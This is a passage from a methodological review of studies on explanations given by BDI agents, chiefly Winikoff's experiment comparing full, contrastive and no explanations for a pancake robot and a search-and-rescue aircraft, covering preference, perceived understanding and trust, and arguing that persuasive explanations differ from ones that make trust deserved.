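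The survey also found that people who trusted technology in general tended to trust SAM, with a moderate correlation of 0.46. Winikoff and Sidorenko find this encouraging, because it leaves open the possibility that explanations affect trust too. The survey can't show that they do, since every participant saw all five versions before answering. The statement they rated, "I trust SAM because it can provide me a relevant explanation for its actions", was also ambiguous. Someone who trusted SAM for another reason would not have known how to answer.

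### Contrastive, full or no explanation

Winikoff tested whether it helps to shorten an explanation by using a foil. His experiment is the most informative of those on BDI agents because it measured preference, understanding and trust separately and included a group that received no explanations.

Winikoff recruited adults who were fluent in English through an online platform and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenarios about each of two systems, a pancake robot and an unmanned search and rescue aircraft. Each scenario described a situation and what the system did next. Software generated the explanations from a goal-plan tree, and Winikoff put them into English by hand.

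Winikoff excluded 30 of the 161 respondents because they failed at least one attention check, which asked them to agree with something clearly false. He excluded another 27 because their answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. He had asked one question about trust after each scenario and a longer set after each system, and he removed people whose two scores differed by 2 or more points out of 10.

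This second check may be a weakness because it selects people by the outcome that the experiment measures. If one type of explanation made people's trust less steady, the check would have removed more people from that group. This probably did not happen on a large scale, since the averages Winikoff reports imply that 34 people remained in the contrastive group and 35 in the full group, which leaves 35 in the group without explanations.

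#### What people preferred

At the end of the survey, all the participants, including those who had received no explanations, compared the full and contrastive explanations side by side:

| What the system did | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the ingredients from the cupboard | Five reasons | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | Three reasons | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
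| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | Four reasons | It has a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | Four reasons | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| Gave supplies to a first responder | Seven reasons | It is with the responder and is holding the supplies, which it has not yet delivered | Neither |
| Flew towards the depot | Seven reasons | It is not holding the supplies and is not at the depot | Neither |

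The first four preferences were statistically significant. For the flight to the depot, opinion was divided, with one cluster of people on each side.

A mismatched foil probably spoiled the spatula explanation, and the mismatch is even clearer in the charging station scenario, where the preference for the full explanation was strongest. The aircraft had agreed to guide a responder, but its battery was low. Winikoff used charging the battery as the foil, so the contrastive explanation was that the aircraft was not yet at the charging station. It left out the low battery because that would have been a reason for charging too. Most readers would probably have wondered why the aircraft wasn't guiding the responder, and the low battery alone answers that question.

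People therefore preferred the shorter explanation when it kept the reason they needed, such as the missing mixer, but they didn't prefer short explanations in general.

The side-by-side comparison may also exaggerate how much the difference matters. During the scenarios, each participant saw only one type of explanation and rated its quality and level of detail. These ratings did not differ significantly between the two types in any of the six scenarios.

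#### What people thought they understood

Participants given contrastive explanations reported a significantly better understanding only in the scenario about mixing by hand (p = 0.041). This is weak evidence, because with six tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, there is roughly a one in four chance of at least one such result even if the explanations make no difference.

The question also measured how well people thought they understood the system, not how well they actually understood it. Winikoff adopted it from Buçinca and colleagues, who warn in the title of their 2020 paper that subjective measures can be misleading. A stricter test would be to describe a new situation and ask people to predict what the robot would do.

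In the first two pancake scenarios, the contrastive group was more confident than the full group that the system had done what it should (p = 0.005 and p = 0.040). The differences in three of the other four scenarios just missed significance.

#### How far people trusted the systems

The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full group did. These are the median scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

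| Group | Pancake robot | Search-and-rescue aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| No explanations | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full explanations | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last row has two figures in each cell because the paper gives the full group's medians as 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the aircraft in one passage, and the other way round in the next. The preprint and the published version both have this inconsistency, which does not change the order of the groups.

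The difference in trust between the contrastive and full groups was significant for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and, less clearly, for the aircraft (p = 0.042). In its last two scenarios, the aircraft has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanations include the reason "I have a task to guide the first responder", which the contrastive explanations omit. The full group therefore twice read a reason that didn't fit the situation, shortly before rating their trust in the aircraft. This could account for some of their lower trust in it, but not for the stronger result with the pancake robot.

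Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Median trust was slightly higher in the group given contrastive explanations than in the group given none, and slightly lower in the group given full explanations, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance in groups of about 35. As with SAM, people who trusted technology more in general tended to trust each system more, with correlations of 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the aircraft.

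#### When an explanation made things worse

In the scenarios with the spatula and the charging station, people who received full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). These were also the two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. People's preferences when comparing explanations were therefore a poor guide to how an explanation affected them.

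Winikoff speculates that an explanation may reduce confidence if it is too long or complex. The results don't fit this idea well, because the full explanations in these two scenarios had only four reasons each, and the ones with seven reasons did not have the same effect.

Another possibility is that an explanation prompts people to look for faults. Someone who reads only that an aircraft with a low battery flew towards a charging station may find nothing to question. If the aircraft adds that one of its goals is to support search-and-rescue operations, the reader may start to wonder about the responder it had agreed to guide. The experiment was not designed to test this. It also looked for such an effect in six scenarios, so the two results need repeating.

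### More trust and deserved trust

Winikoff counts higher trust as an improvement because he regards the systems in his scenarios as trustworthy. Their actions do seem sensible, but this means the experiment can't distinguish an explanation that helps people judge a system from one that merely reassures them.

A firefighter agent that makes victims wait at every fire may sometimes be right by chance. After such an incident, a trainee who found its explanation convincing would trust the agent more, whereas a good explanation would lower her trust by showing that the agent always makes victims wait.

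Testing whether explanations make people's trust more accurate requires faulty agents as well as sound ones. An explanation that works should raise trust in the sound agents and lower it in the faulty ones. None of the studies described here made this comparison, so their results on trust show only how persuasive the explanations were.

Research on self-driving vehicles has come closer to testing what people can do with an explanation. Winikoff cites a 2021 study by Omeiza and colleagues, which compared contrastive explanations with ordinary answers to "why?". Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding, but they made people significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.
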